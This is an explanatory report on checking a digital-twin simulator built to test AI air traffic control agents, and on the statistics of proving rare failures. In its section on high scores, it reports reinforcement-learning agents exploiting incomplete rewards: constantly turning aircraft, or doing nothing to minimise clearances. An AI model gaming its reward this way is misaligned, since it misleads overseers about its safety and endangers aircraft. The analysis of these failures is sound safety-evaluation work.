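Pepper and colleagues checked the twin against logs of trainees' runs at the college. They started it with the positions and routes in each log, issued the trainee's clearances at the same simulated times, and every six seconds measured the distance between each aircraft and its counterpart in the log. Trainees had run each of the 31 practice exercises 32 times, so the check covered many sequences of clearances for the same opening traffic. College instructors suggested error limits of 2.5 nautical miles horizontally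 and 5 flight levels (500 feet) vertically, because they thought smaller errors were unlikely to change the conflicts. The average errors in all 31 exercises were well within these limits.

Carvell and colleagues applied the same limits to the three examination exercises, using runs from November 2024 to June 2025.

| Examination exercise | Trainee runs | Aircraft within both limits | Mean horizontal error | Mean vertical error |
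|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 100% | 0.25 nautical miles | 10 feet |
| 2 | 16 | 97.9% | 0.26 nautical miles | 32 feet |
| 3 | 12 | 92.1% | 0.17 nautical miles | 37 feet |

The third exercise has the smallest average horizontal error but also the most aircraft outside the limits, about one in thirteen. A low average error therefore doesn't rule out large errors for a few aircraft. Carvell and colleagues examined the aircraft outside the limits by hand to confirm that none created an unintended conflict or removed an intended one.

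That manual check was necessary because the limits are loose for pairs of aircraft. Each limit is half the separation minimum, so two aircraft displaced by 2.5 miles in opposite directions could be 5 miles closer together or further apart than the instructor intended. Typical errors are much smaller. If two aircraft are each a quarter of a mile out of position, the distance between them changes by half a mile at most. That matters only in close cases, such as the crossing example, where the speed change left 5.4 miles of separation.

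Carvell and colleagues calculated the percentages only for aircraft that the twin could in principle reproduce. They excluded aircraft that never entered the sector and any that received a clearance the twin does not support. More importantly, the check compares one simulator with another. ACE's aircraft are far more predictable than real ones because their mass is known and they have no individual quirks in how they are flown. The results are good evidence that an agent takes nearly the same examination as a trainee, but they do not show whether either simulator resembles real traffic over London.

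### Generated descents and real ones

Project Bluebird had to check whether its generated flights vary as much as real flights do, and in the same way. The descent data came from radar over England and Wales between July and September 2019. After cleaning, they contained 116,066 descents by 13 aircraft types, including 41,011 by the 737-800. Hodgkin and colleagues fitted the model for each type to 80% of that type's descents and kept the other 20% for testing.

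Pepper and colleagues compared the twin's generated 737-800 descents with the held-back real ones by the time taken to reach the bottom of the descent. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the two distributions of times was 0.158, and the Wasserstein distance was 31.8 seconds.

Both measures use the share of flights that have finished descending within a given time. Plotted against time, this share rises from 0 to 1, giving one curve for the real flights and another for the generated ones. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves. A value of 0.158 means that at some moment the two shares differ by 15.8 percentage points. For example, 50% of the real flights might have finished when 65.8% of the generated ones had. The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves. It equals the average difference in descent time, here 31.8 seconds, when both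 sets of flights are ranked from quickest to slowest and paired by rank.

The measures complement each other. If every generated descent took exactly a minute too long, the Wasserstein distance would be 60 seconds no matter how spread out the real times were. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would be large if the real times were tightly bunched and small if they were widely spread.

At these values, the generated descents differ detectably from the real ones if each sample had at least 500 flights, because two random samples of that size from the same population would rarely produce a Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance above 0.09. It is harder to decide whether the difference matters. Keane and colleagues set no pass mark, partly because BADA gives only one path and so cannot serve as a benchmark for a distribution. For now, they rely on visual similarity and on improvement over their own earlier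 models. A simple additional check would be to compare the real descents of one month with those of the next. If the simulated descents differ from July's real descents no more than August's do, the simulator is probably good enough for most purposes.

Other quantities matched about equally well. For airspeed, Keane and colleagues report Wasserstein distances of 2.7 knots at high altitude and 4.5 knots lower down, and for descent rate about 180 feet per minute at both. Hodgkin and colleagues also tried a normalising flow, a neural-network method for learning complicated distributions, which may give a better match. For the 737-800's airspeed at one important altitude, it reduced the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance from 0.15 to 0.08. The twin Keane and colleagues describe uses the simpler Gaussian model, which may be safer for rare aircraft types, where the flow seemed to overfit.

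For safety testing, the greater worry is that both measures are insensitive to rare flights. If one real descent in a hundred took ten minutes longer than anything in the generated set, and all the others matched perfectly, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance would be only 0.01 and the Wasserstein distance 6 seconds. Both are far better than the twin's actual scores, yet the missing flights might be the ones an agent would handle badly. Hodgkin and colleagues did find behaviour missing from the tails, where the model failed to reproduce some real 737 descents that start slowly and then steepen.

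The comparison also leaves out many ordinary descents. Hodgkin and colleagues wanted to model aircraft descending freely, without speed restrictions or instructions to be level by a certain point, and cleaned the data accordingly. Controllers routinely give such instructions. A good match on free descents is a good start, but constrained descents need a separate check.

### A week of real flights

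A decision-support tool has to predict what each aircraft will do, which is harder than predicting how 737s behave as a group. Pepper and colleagues took a week of traffic recorded from 1 July 2019 and started the twin from the aircraft's actual positions, routes and clearances. For each flight, they compared the twin's most likely path and the path predicted by standard BADA with the path the aircraft flew.

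For descending 737-800s, the twin's average error in descent rate was 566 feet per minute, 44% lower than BADA's 1,009. Its airspeed error was 16.8 knots, 27% lower than BADA's 23.0. However, the test favoured the twin in two ways. The test week fell within the three months that supplied the training data, so the twin was probably trained on some of the same flights, and certainly on flights from the same season. The test also used winds from the ERA5 reconstruction, whereas a tool in live use would have only a forecast. A week from another year, with forecast winds, would be a more demanding test.

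If the twin's average error of 566 feet per minute persisted in the same direction, the aircraft would be 1,000 feet from its predicted altitude, the full vertical separation minimum, in about 106 seconds. With BADA's average error, this would take about 59 seconds.

In practice the error often does not persist. The figure is an average of absolute errors, so an aircraft that descends too fast for one minute and too slowly for the next adds to the average both times but may end up at the right altitude. The error also shrinks when the descent ends. If a controller clears an aircraft to FL250, both the real aircraft and the predicted one should stop there. A controller who wants to keep it above traffic at FL240 therefore does not need to know its descent rate, which is much of the appeal of ensured separation.

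New radar data also help, but only partly. In the six seconds between updates, a descent-rate error of 566 feet per minute adds up to only 57 feet, and restarting the prediction from the latest position removes this accumulated error. But if the model still has the wrong descent rate for the aircraft, its next two-minute prediction will be just as wrong as the last.

The model therefore has to adapt to each flight as the flight progresses. *Fast Surrogate Models for Adaptive Aircraft Trajectory Prediction in En route Airspace* (Pepper, Thomas and Xuereb Conti, 2026) uses a particle filter, which maintains many candidate versions of the same flight, each with its own performance. At every radar return, the filter gives more weight to the candidates that match the return and gradually replaces those that do not. Its estimates of when aircraft would reach the top of the climb and the bottom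 of the descent were 46.3% and 64.7% better, respectively, than those of the best method in the comparison. The twin's published checks do not include this refinement, which Pepper and colleagues list as continuing work.

The 566 figure measures error on individual flights, while the descent study compared averages, so both can be correct. In that study, the average descent rate of generated 737-800s was within 30 feet per minute of the real average at the altitude examined most closely. A model can match the average over thousands of flights and still be far off on each one. Agents in a simulator mainly need realistic variety, so comparing distributions is the more important test for them, but individual errors matter more for a tool that warns controllers about particular aircraft.

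For either use, an average is a weak basis for a safety claim. Keane and colleagues propose to test whether the twin's 95% ranges contain the true value 95% of the time. For operational use, they suggest looking at extreme errors instead of averages. They state that they do not yet claim to have assured the twin for its intended use, and the published figures are part of the evidence for the broader argument that it is fit for that use.

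### Traffic that does not react

A recording of a busy day shows only how aircraft responded to the clearances controllers actually gave. An agent will give different ones. If a controller started a descent at 10:04 and the agent starts it at 09:58, the recording doesn't show how that flight would have descended six minutes earlier. The one-week test avoided this problem by reissuing the real controllers' clearances, so the errors it measured are for aircraft under human control. It did not check the aircraft model under an agent that gives dozens of small turns or uses speed in ways that controllers seldom do.

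Replayed neighbouring sectors cannot make room for an aircraft that leaves the agent's sector at the wrong level, and they cannot adjust the traffic they send in. A real controller who sees the next sector struggling may slow some aircraft down or offer them at different levels, but the replay delivers every flight at its recorded time, however far behind the agent has fallen. The test is therefore harder than real life for an overloaded agent, but probably easier in quieter traffic, because no neighbour ever calls to change an agreement.

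Recorded data contains no reactions to the agent, so more of it would not solve this problem. People controlling the neighbouring sectors can react. In an early trial that Karp and Iannotta describe, an agent controlled historic traffic in the London Middle sector while human controllers directed historic traffic in the sector above.

### Events and airspace outside the checks

The twin's simulated pilots can delay or misunderstand a clearance, but Pepper and colleagues report no comparison with real pilots' mistakes. A tester can set an error rate of one in a hundred clearances and see whether the agent detects the errors. Without data from real radio exchanges, the tester cannot know whether that rate is realistic, or whether real misunderstandings cluster in busy periods or among similar callsigns.

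The data interface also removes radio congestion. If an instruction and the pilot's reply together take ten seconds, one frequency can carry at most six exchanges a minute, and fewer once pilots start making requests. Testers could apply this limit to an agent's log after the run and count the clearances that would have been late. It would be better to impose the limit during the run, because an agent may choose a different plan if it can account for the delay.

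Simulated equipment failures are hard to validate because there are few real examples to compare them with. *AIRHILT* (2025), which describes a simulator for testing conflict-detection assistants with pilots and controllers, notes that safety-critical events are rare in public data. Test designers therefore have to construct them with expert help, and narrowing the gap between real and simulated incidents is still very difficult. A simulator may reproduce the cause of a radio failure correctly but not its effects, for instance if every other pilot carries on as though nothing had happened.

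Keane and colleagues exclude military and police aircraft except where they affect civil traffic. Recorded civil flights still show the detours they made around military activity, but a flight under the agent's control no longer follows its recorded path. Unless the simulator explicitly represents the closed airspace, the agent may send the flight straight through it. The twin also does not support some routine instructions, such as a speed change that takes effect at a given distance before a waypoint, and it treats "220 knots or greater" as exactly 220.

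A larger omission is the airspace near the airports, because the twin has only a simplified version of the London Terminal Control Centre, which handles arrivals and departures for the main London airports. Hodgkin and colleagues stopped their descent model at FL150 because traffic below that level follows detailed arrival procedures, with their own turns and speed limits, and each arrival route would probably need its own model. The accuracy figures above therefore can't be assumed to hold for an agent that sequences arrivals into Heathrow.

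Researchers sometimes have good reason to use artificial traffic instead of realistic traffic. *On the Feasibility of Image-Based Representations for Air Traffic Complexity Estimation* (2026) used artificial BlueSky traffic to train a model that judges complexity from radar images, because controllers prevent many complicated situations from arising in real traffic. To keep the experiment controlled, the study accepted the absence of normal procedures, controllers' interventions and changing conditions, and it left real traffic for later work. That is reasonable for testing whether a method can work at all, but if a system is meant to enter service, simulation results need to be checked against evidence from outside the simulator. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) makes this point about collision avoidance, where developers use simulation for situations too dangerous to fly and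 flight tests for the complexity that simulation may miss.

### Controllers in the simulator and at work

When controllers take part in a test, testers need to check their behaviour as well as the aircraft's. Even when nobody is watching them, controllers in a simulator know that nobody can die, so they could take more risks than usual. They also know that the experimenters have probably arranged for something to happen in the next half hour, whereas hours of a real shift may be uneventful, so they could watch more closely than usual.

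One simple approach is to ask the participants. In *Safety vs. Security* (2019), researchers put 30 pilots through simulated attacks on cockpit systems and asked whether they would have responded the same way in a real aircraft. All 30 said yes for attacks on the collision-avoidance system, 28 for the landing guidance and 27 for the ground-proximity warning. They rated the set-up as "somewhat" limiting, mainly because they had no second crew member and the controls were generic. The answers are mildly reassuring, but the participants were pilots rather than controllers, and people don't always predict accurately what they would do under real pressure.

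Observing controllers' behaviour would provide stronger evidence. *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks* (2025) describes a series of increasingly realistic environments for studying controllers, ending with tests on the job. It warns that these tests can be disruptive and may require certification. A less intrusive method would use the logs that control centres already produce. Researchers could compare how the same controllers handle similar traffic in the simulator and at work, including how early they act on a conflict, how much spacing they leave and how many clearances they give. If controllers leave seven miles between crossing aircraft at work and six in the simulator, a tool that encourages them to leave six in the simulator has not necessarily made them less careful.

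## Automated test runs and the problem of rare failures

A test without people can run as fast as the computer allows. Pepper and colleagues report that the Bluebird twin runs one sector at about 50 times real speed, the simplest scenarios at up to 200 times, and the whole London area at about 10 times. With 5 to 15 merged sectors open, one hour of computing for the whole area yields about 50 to 150 hours of sector traffic, at least as much as a typical single-sector run. Ten copies of one sector, left running for 12 hours overnight, simulate about 6,000 hours of traffic, which is several working years for a controller.

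A slow agent can cancel this advantage. Simple rules and small neural networks produce decisions almost instantly, but a large language model may need several seconds for each one, during which the simulator pauses.

### What the software counts

Nobody can watch 6,000 hours of traffic, so the twin calculates scores as it runs. For safety, it counts losses of separation and computes what Pepper and colleagues call assured-safety indicators. For efficiency, it measures fuel use and 3Di, a British score for how far a flight's path departs from the ideal one in three dimensions. It also checks whether flights met the conditions agreed with neighbouring sectors and counts the clearances the agent issued.

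Even losses of separation take some care to count. If two aircraft at the same level fly 4 miles apart for a minute, a program could count this as one event or as ten six-second steps. Either way, a gap of 4 miles would count the same as a gap of 400 feet.

Testers also have to choose what to divide by. *Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (2025) scores resolution methods by the share of conflicts that they keep from becoming losses of separation:

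share prevented = (conflicts − losses of separation) / conflicts

The study generated its encounters in BlueSky in advance, so every method faced the same ones and the comparison was fair. The formula works less well for an agent that runs a sector, because the agent's own clearances can create conflicts. Suppose one agent faces 100 conflicts and fails to prevent two losses of separation, for a score of 98%. A second agent has the same result on those 100 conflicts, but its clearances create 100 more, and it resolves all but one of those. It scores higher, at 98.5%, despite having three losses. Losses per flight hour would rank the two agents correctly.

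Ensured separation is harder to score because it concerns what would happen if the agent did nothing more. A tester can copy the simulation at a random moment, withhold all further clearances, and run the copy forward many times with different climb rates and pilot delays. If the aircraft stay apart in nearly every run, the agent had ensured separation at that moment. In the earlier example, EAST1 and NORTH1 cross at right angles at FL330. An agent that slows NORTH1 after 90 seconds keeps them 5.05 miles apart as they pass, so separation is never lost. But in a copy taken at 60 seconds, before the agent has acted, the aircraft come within 2.8 miles of each other. The check needs a grace period after aircraft enter the sector, since they may already be in conflict when they arrive.

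### How recent agents have scored

*BlueSky-Gym* (Groot, Leto and colleagues, 2024) introduced seven standard tasks for comparing agents, such as leaving a busy sector safely or merging into a stream of arrivals. The software generates each scenario at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a sequence of actions. Groot and colleagues trained four reinforcement-learning algorithms for two million steps on each task. None was best on every task, and two made no progress on merging.

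Those results are mainly useful as a starting point. In each task the agent steers one aircraft while the others follow fixed logic, which is closer to a pilot's job than a controller's. Groot and colleagues also published curves of average reward, and an air traffic provider cannot tell from these how often aircraft came too close to each other. Project Bluebird's open-source environments support either one agent or several.

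*Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, from January 2026, reports failures in a comparison of two agents that controlled a pair of aircraft at FL300 using only turns. One agent had 37 actions to choose from, including turns of up to 90 degrees. The other had five: doing nothing, or turning either aircraft 10 degrees left or right. A program combined this agent's repeated small turns into one larger instruction. Over 100 half-hour episodes, the five-action agent had one loss of separation and the 37-action agent had nine.

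If the two agents were equally good, chance would produce a gap this large only about 2% of the time. But the study compared two trained networks, and retraining either from a different random start might produce a better or worse agent, so the evidence about the methods themselves is weaker. Neither agent is close to operational use. The better one issued an average of 81 instructions per episode to just two aircraft, or one every 22 seconds. The run illustrated in the study needed only seven instructions, so either it was very unusual or its instructions were counted differently.

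A success rate depends on how a study defines success. *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) reports 94.1% success in dense traffic and about 59% fewer near mid-air collisions than the next-best method. An episode counts as a success if the aircraft reaches its destination without coming within 0.2 kilometres of another aircraft, even if it loses separation on the way. The en route separation minimum is 5 nautical miles, or about 9.3 kilometres. Even by this definition, the agent failed in about one episode in 17. The study reports losses of separation separately, but a reader who sees only the success rate could easily misunderstand it.

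Language models came into this research more recently. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun connected models to BlueSky and gave them tools to read the traffic, check for conflicts and send commands. They wrote 120 scenarios with two, three or four aircraft that would collide if nobody intervened. GPT-4o, working alone, resolved 112 of them. Of the other eight, four ended in a loss of separation and four in a near miss or collision. With access to a library of notes from earlier conflicts, it resolved 119 and lost separation in one.

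The figure of 119 probably overstates how well the agent would handle new traffic. Andriuškevičius and Sun kept 110 notes "out of a possible 120", which suggests that the notes came from the same 120 scenarios used in the test. If so, the agent could often look up a solution, with the callsigns removed, to the same scenario it was being tested on.

The researchers then improved the prompts and reran only the scenarios that had failed. GPT-4o working alone now resolved all eight of its earlier failures. Retesting only the failures tends to overstate improvement. The new prompts might have broken some of the 112 scenarios that had worked before, which were not rerun. Language models also give varying answers. If an agent had a 93% chance of solving each scenario, independently on each run, it would fail about eight of 120, and rerunning those eight with the same prompts would fix about seven.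 A fair retest would have covered all 120, preferably with new scenarios as well.

Later work uses newer methods but still reports failures. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction* (2026) fine-tuned a language model to keep small drones apart in BlueSky, where some drones followed the model and others followed fixed rules. Before fine-tuning, the model had a very low success rate and many near mid-air collisions. Training on examples that matched human preferences gave the best overall results in all three test scenarios. Success meant completing the flight without a near mid-air collision, a much weaker requirement than the separation minima for airliners.

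### High scores and poor controlling

Carvell and colleagues recorded no loss of separation in any of their examinations of AI agents, but they still named safety as the most important area for improvement. An agent can keep aircraft apart by luck, or by relying on a correction that it has yet to make, so the absence of separation losses does not establish that it controls traffic safely.

The action-stacking study makes a similar criticism of earlier reinforcement-learning research that penalises only losses of separation. Such a reward treats a gap of 5.01 miles and a gap of 15 miles as equally good, which allows many solutions that controllers would consider extremely unsafe. The study's own penalty uses the predicted gap instead:

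penalty = (1 − *d*/150) × e^(−(*s*/5)²)

Here *d* is the current distance between the aircraft and *s* is their predicted closest distance, both in nautical miles. EAST1 and NORTH1 start 59.5 miles apart with a predicted closest distance of 2.8 miles, which gives a penalty of 0.44. If NORTH1 slows immediately, the predicted closest distance rises to 5.9 miles and the penalty falls to 0.15. A solution that leaves 10 miles between them reduces the penalty to 0.01. The agent therefore learns to act early and to leave more than the legal minimum separation.

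The rest of that study's reward has a gap, because the bonus at the end of an episode does not depend on maintaining separation. The agent earns up to 35 points for reaching the exit correctly, staying inside the airspace and issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft. It could lose separation briefly and still receive the full bonus, although it would incur the penalty above, at double weight, in every step of the approach.

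Leaving something out of the reward can produce absurd behaviour. The study also trained an agent without any penalty for issuing instructions. It learned to keep two aircraft near the centre of their routes, which the reward measured, by constantly turning them left and right, issuing an average of 113 instructions per episode. Adding a penalty for frequent instructions reduced the average to 14.5, and combining small turns into larger ones reduced it to 7.2.

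A reward for issuing few clearances can also be exploited, because an agent that does nothing issues the fewest. Combining the metrics into one total doesn't solve the problem either. If a loss of separation deducts 100 points and each clearance deducts one, an agent scores higher by allowing the loss whenever preventing it would take more than 100 clearances. Fuel scores can favour an agent that keeps aircraft high until the last moment and leaves a steep descent to the next sector. Pepper and colleagues evidently expect such behaviour, since they designed the twin's reinforcement-learning rewards to be robust to exploitation.

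Language models can also score well on replies that are operationally wrong. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) had nine models play the controller in a radio conversation, with the pilot's side taken from a real light-aircraft flight around San Francisco Bay. They used several automatic measures of similarity to compare each reply with what the real controller had said. On a measure of shared words, a reply with the right callsign and phrasing but the wrong frequency scores almost full marks, even though it sends the pilot to the wrong controller. The models reliably produced the form of controllers' speech but were weaker on its operational content.

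Ghazanfari and colleagues dealt with this by having another language model grade the replies on seven operational criteria and checking its grades against a human expert's. They also found that errors built up during a conversation. In one case a model kept answering "Roger" and failed to hand the aircraft over to Hayward, the next airport. When they replaced its earlier replies with the real controllers' words, it named the correct facility and frequency. Testing each reply separately would not have revealed this fault.

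Using several metrics makes loopholes harder to exploit, especially if testers keep some of the metrics out of the training reward and set a separate pass mark for safety. But no fixed list closes every loophole, because designers can only write metrics for the kinds of bad controlling they have thought of.

### Searching for failures

Once an agent is fairly good, random testing becomes inefficient because almost every run ends safely. Testers can instead search for failures deliberately, and several methods let them do this while keeping track of how likely the failures are.

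Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more common in the test runs, then corrects the estimate for that change. Suppose an agent always slows NORTH1 after 60 seconds. The new speed has to take effect by about 95 seconds, so the aircraft lose separation if the pilot takes more than 35 seconds to respond. If pilots' delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 5 seconds, the probability of a delay over 35 seconds is e⁻⁷, or about 1 in 1,100. Ordinary random testing needs about 110,000 runs to estimate this probability with a standard error of 10% of its value.

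If the program instead draws the delays from an exponential distribution with a mean of 35 seconds, about 37% of the runs fail. It gives each failure a weight equal to the delay's probability density under the real distribution divided by its density under the altered one. For a delay of *x* seconds, the weight is 7e^(−6*x*/35), which is 0.017 at 35 seconds and smaller for longer delays. Adding up the weights and dividing by the total number of runs gives an unbiased estimate of the true probability of failure. About 925 runs with the altered distribution give the same precision as 110,000 with the real one.

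Testers can struggle to know what to alter. In this example, the pilot's delay is the only cause of failure, but a real sector has many aircraft with different speeds and climb rates, as well as varying winds. If a tester makes long delays more common but the real danger is an unusually slow climb, importance sampling can give a worse estimate than plain random testing.

Splitting methods need less knowledge of the cause. The tester defines a series of stages on the way to a failure, such as a predicted gap below 10 miles, then below 7. Whenever a run reaches a stage, the program saves that moment and starts many new runs from it, with fresh random behaviour. If there are six stages and one run in ten reaches each stage from the one before, the probability of failure is one in a million. For a standard error of 10%, plain random testing would need about 100 million runs, while splitting would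 need about 32,000 partial runs in the ideal case. Henk Blom and colleagues in the Netherlands developed methods of this kind for air traffic in the 2000s, to estimate the collision risk if aircraft separated themselves without a controller.

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced it in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), where they applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when a collision is close. A search program controls the random parts of the simulation, such as how the aircraft manoeuvre and when pilots respond. It earns reward for bringing the aircraft closer together and loses reward for choosing improbable events, so it avoids failures that depend on a very unlikely series of events. Over many attempts, it learns which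 choices tend to earn more reward.

Lee and colleagues found near mid-air collisions in encounters with two aircraft and with three. Their search found more of them than ordinary random sampling did, and those it found were more probable. The designers could then study those encounters and decide whether to change the system. The same approach would suit tests of an AI agent in a simulator whose random behaviour can be controlled.

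Stress testing finds failures but doesn't by itself estimate how often they happen, because it concentrates on the conditions most likely to cause them. Importance sampling and splitting do estimate a rate, but splitting works best when danger builds up gradually, and some software failures give no warning. In Andriuškevičius and Sun's tests, one language model wrote the plan and another turned it into commands, and the second sometimes skipped instructions to hold an aircraft at its present level. If that aircraft is already descending, everything may look normal until it gets too close to another aircraft. Such faults are probably easier to find by reading logs and checking that every planned instruction reached the simulator.

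### How many hours without a failure are enough?

If an agent fails at a constant rate of *λ* per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−*λT*). This probability falls to 5% when *λT* equals ln 20, or 2.996. A test of *T* hours with no failures therefore gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/*T* on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than this bound, fewer than 5% of tests of that length would finish without a failure.

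Project Bluebird gave each agent three half-hour examination runs. If an agent has no failures in those 1.5 hours, the upper bound on its failure rate is two per hour. That bound is almost useless as a measurement, because losing separation every 30 minutes would be unacceptable. The examinations are useful because instructors can judge how the agent works, which the formula does not take into account.

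| Test with no failures | Hours of traffic | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three half-hour runs | 1.5 | 2 per hour |
| 100 half-hour episodes | 50 | 1 in 17 hours |
| One sector for a year | 8,760 | 1 in 2,920 hours |
| 1,000 simulator copies at 50 times real speed, for one day | 1.2 million | 1 in 400,000 hours |
| The same copies for 25 days | 30 million | 1 in 10 million hours |

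A well-funded organisation could simulate the 30 million hours in the last line of the table. A thousand copies of the simulator running at 50 times real speed cover 50,000 hours of traffic every hour, so the full run would take 600 hours, or 25 days.

This assumes that the test produces no failures. With one failure, the bound rises from 3/*T* to about 4.7/*T*, and the test has to last nearly 40 days to support the same claim. If the developers repair the agent after the failure, the repaired agent is a new system and strictly speaking needs its own 30 million hours. They could count the earlier hours only if they showed that the repair left everything else unchanged. They may be able to show this for a small change to a rule, but it is hard to show for a retrained neural network.

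Language models would make the test take far more computing time. Andriuškevičius and Sun's prompts for four-aircraft conflicts reached 8,000 tokens, the word fragments a model processes. An agent that read that much at every six-second step would process 4.8 million tokens per hour of traffic. The fast commercial service in their study handled 38,543 input tokens per second. At that speed, 30 million hours of traffic would take about 118 years, or 43 days with a thousand such services in parallel. A single complex conflict would have taken more than ten minutes on the university computer they also tried.

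The bound applies to success rates too. An agent that resolves all of 120 randomly chosen conflicts could still fail on about 2.5% of conflicts. In a sector with 20 conflicts an hour, that would mean one failure every two hours on average.

### What the calculation assumes

The 3/*T* bound requires the runs to be independent. Running one scenario a thousand times with the same seed adds no information after the first run, and changing only the wind adds very little. Ghazanfari and colleagues collected 19,440 replies from their models, but all were replies to the same 36 transmissions from one flight. The sample is large for comparing prompts and models, but very small for estimating how often a model would make mistakes on other flights.

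The mix of scenarios also has to match the conditions the agent will face. Suppose severe thunderstorms affect one hour in 200, and the agent fails once in every 100 of those hours. These failures then occur about once in 20,000 hours overall, but a test run only in fair weather could last 30 million hours without revealing them. Testers can include extra storms to get more information about them, as long as they weight the results by how common storms really are.

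The most important assumption is that the simulator is correct, because running it longer does not reduce its errors. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a hazard that would make the agent fail once in 1,000 hours. That possibility alone gives an expected failure rate of one in 100,000 hours, a hundred times the rate that the 25-day test was meant to rule out. Running the test for another 25 years would not lower it. At some point, checking the simulator for a day becomes much more useful than running it for another.

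Real traffic data can't fully settle whether the simulator is missing rare hazards. If the London centre had ten merged sectors open day and night for ten years, it would accumulate 876,000 sector-hours. A hazard that occurs once in 10 million sector-hours would probably not appear in that record. Even if developers compared the simulator with every recorded hour and found no missing hazard, the 3/*T* bound would only rule out missing hazards more common than about one in 290,000 sector-hours. They would need other reasons to believe that the simulator is complete, such as an understanding of how equipment fails.

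The Bluebird twin's limit on unusual descents shows how such an error could arise. Even 30 million simulated hours would contain no 737 much slower than the slowest in the training data, but real controllers would eventually meet one.

### Safety targets

The rate of one in 10 million sector-hours is illustrative but roughly realistic. Eurocontrol's safety requirement ESARR 4, published in 2001, set a maximum tolerable rate of 1.55 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, or about one in 65 million flight hours, for accidents to commercial aircraft to which air traffic management directly contributes. When the International Civil Aviation Organization assesses the risk of collision en route, it uses a target of 5 × 10⁻⁹ fatal accidents per flight hour, or one in 200 million, separately for each dimension in which aircraft can lose separation.

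These targets are set per flight hour, and a sector contains many flights at once. If a sector has 15 aircraft on average, one failure in 10 million sector-hours is one in 150 million flight hours. Testing an agent against the Eurocontrol figure would take 194 million flight hours without an accident, which is 13 million sector-hours, or 11 days on the thousand copies. But the target covers all of air traffic management, including radar, radio and the work of every other sector, so a single agent could be allowed only part of the target accident rate. If its share were a tenth, the test would take about three and a half months.

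The targets also concern accidents, while simulations mostly count losses of separation. Aircraft that lose separation by coming within 5 miles of each other usually still miss, and pilots and onboard warning systems provide further protection. A test that requires zero losses is therefore stricter than the target. A developer could instead show a modest rate of losses and multiply it by the probability that a loss becomes a collision. However, that probability comes from losses under human controllers and may not apply to an agent, which might have fewer losses but worse ones, for example because it doesn't notice the conflict at all.

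### Butler and Finelli's argument

Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA argued that testing cannot show whether software is safe enough for the most critical uses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* mainly addresses failure rates below about 10⁻⁷ per hour. At a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, 10,000 copies of a system running in real time would take more than a century, on average, to produce one failure.

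Hardware engineers avoid this problem by testing components separately and combining the results. If two computers each break down once in 10,000 hours for unrelated physical reasons, the chance that both break down in the same hour is about one in 100 million. Software fails because of mistakes in its design, and two copies of a program contain the same mistakes. Developers can have separate teams write different versions, but Butler and Finelli argued that nobody can simply assume those versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) had tested this with 27 versions of one program and a million test inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, partly because different programmers found the same cases difficult. Measuring how often independently written versions fail together at very low rates would again require the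 impossibly long test.

The most obvious reply is that computers are now much faster. If many more copies of the system run, each at 50 times real speed, Butler and Finelli's century of testing becomes an imaginable, though still impractical, computing job. This answers the arithmetic well but the argument as a whole much less well, because running faster than real time requires a simulated world, and the results are only as good as the simulation.

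Another reply is that developers know more about a system than its test results. They may have proved mathematically that part of it works, or have long experience with a similar product. Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), worked out how much this other evidence must contribute. If someone starts with no useful knowledge about a program and sees it run for *T* hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another *T* hours without one is only about half. To be confident about a much longer period, they must have been fairly confident before the test began. A careful reading of the rules might supply some of that confidence for a rule-based agent, but it is less clear what could supply it for a large neural network.

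Developers can also have a much simpler program check every clearance from the agent before it goes to an aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) analysed pairs of this kind, in which the simple part may be entirely free of faults. If the agent fails once in 10,000 hours, a rate that testing can measure, and there is at most a 1 in 1,000 chance that the checker contains any relevant fault, their method would support a combined rate of one failure in 10 million hours. The method does not assume that two faulty programs fail independently, because it relies on the chance that the checker has no faults at all.

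This seems the most promising of the replies for air traffic control, but it works only for failures that a checker can prevent. A checker can block a turn that would put NORTH1 in front of EAST1, but if the agent fails to notice that the two aircraft are already in conflict, there is no instruction to block. The checker would have to detect and resolve the conflict itself, which would make it almost as complicated as the agent. Both programs might also use the same trajectory predictor, in which case both could be wrong about an aircraft that climbs more slowly than predicted.

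A more practical objection is that nobody requires human controllers to complete 30 million hours without a failure. A trainee who passes a few simulator runs provides no better statistical evidence than an agent that passes the same runs. Examiners can accept this limited evidence from trainees because they know a lot about how people learn. Someone who can explain why two aircraft need 1,000 feet between them at FL330 will almost certainly apply the same rule at FL350. This inference is less safe with software. One of the language models in Andriuškevičius and Sun's study produced a sensible-looking plan for two aircraft, but its justification was that a 500-foot gap was more than the required 2,000 feet.

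## Examining an AI agent as a trainee controller

Project Bluebird put two of its agents through the first simulator examination that NATS gives trainee controllers, and neither passed. Carvell and colleagues call the procedure Machine Basic Training, after Area Basic, the five-month course that every new trainee takes at NATS's college. Trainees who pass Area Basic go on to advanced training, so an agent that passed would still have been at an early stage of a controller's education.

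### The course and its machine version

During the five months, trainees study subjects such as aviation law, weather and aircraft performance in the classroom and complete about 30 practice exercises in the simulated Medway sector. An instructor grades each exercise on six competencies: safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and human factors. "Controlling" means technique, such as giving accurate headings and starting climbs and descents at the right time. "Human factors" covers a trainee's recovery from mistakes and attitude to training.

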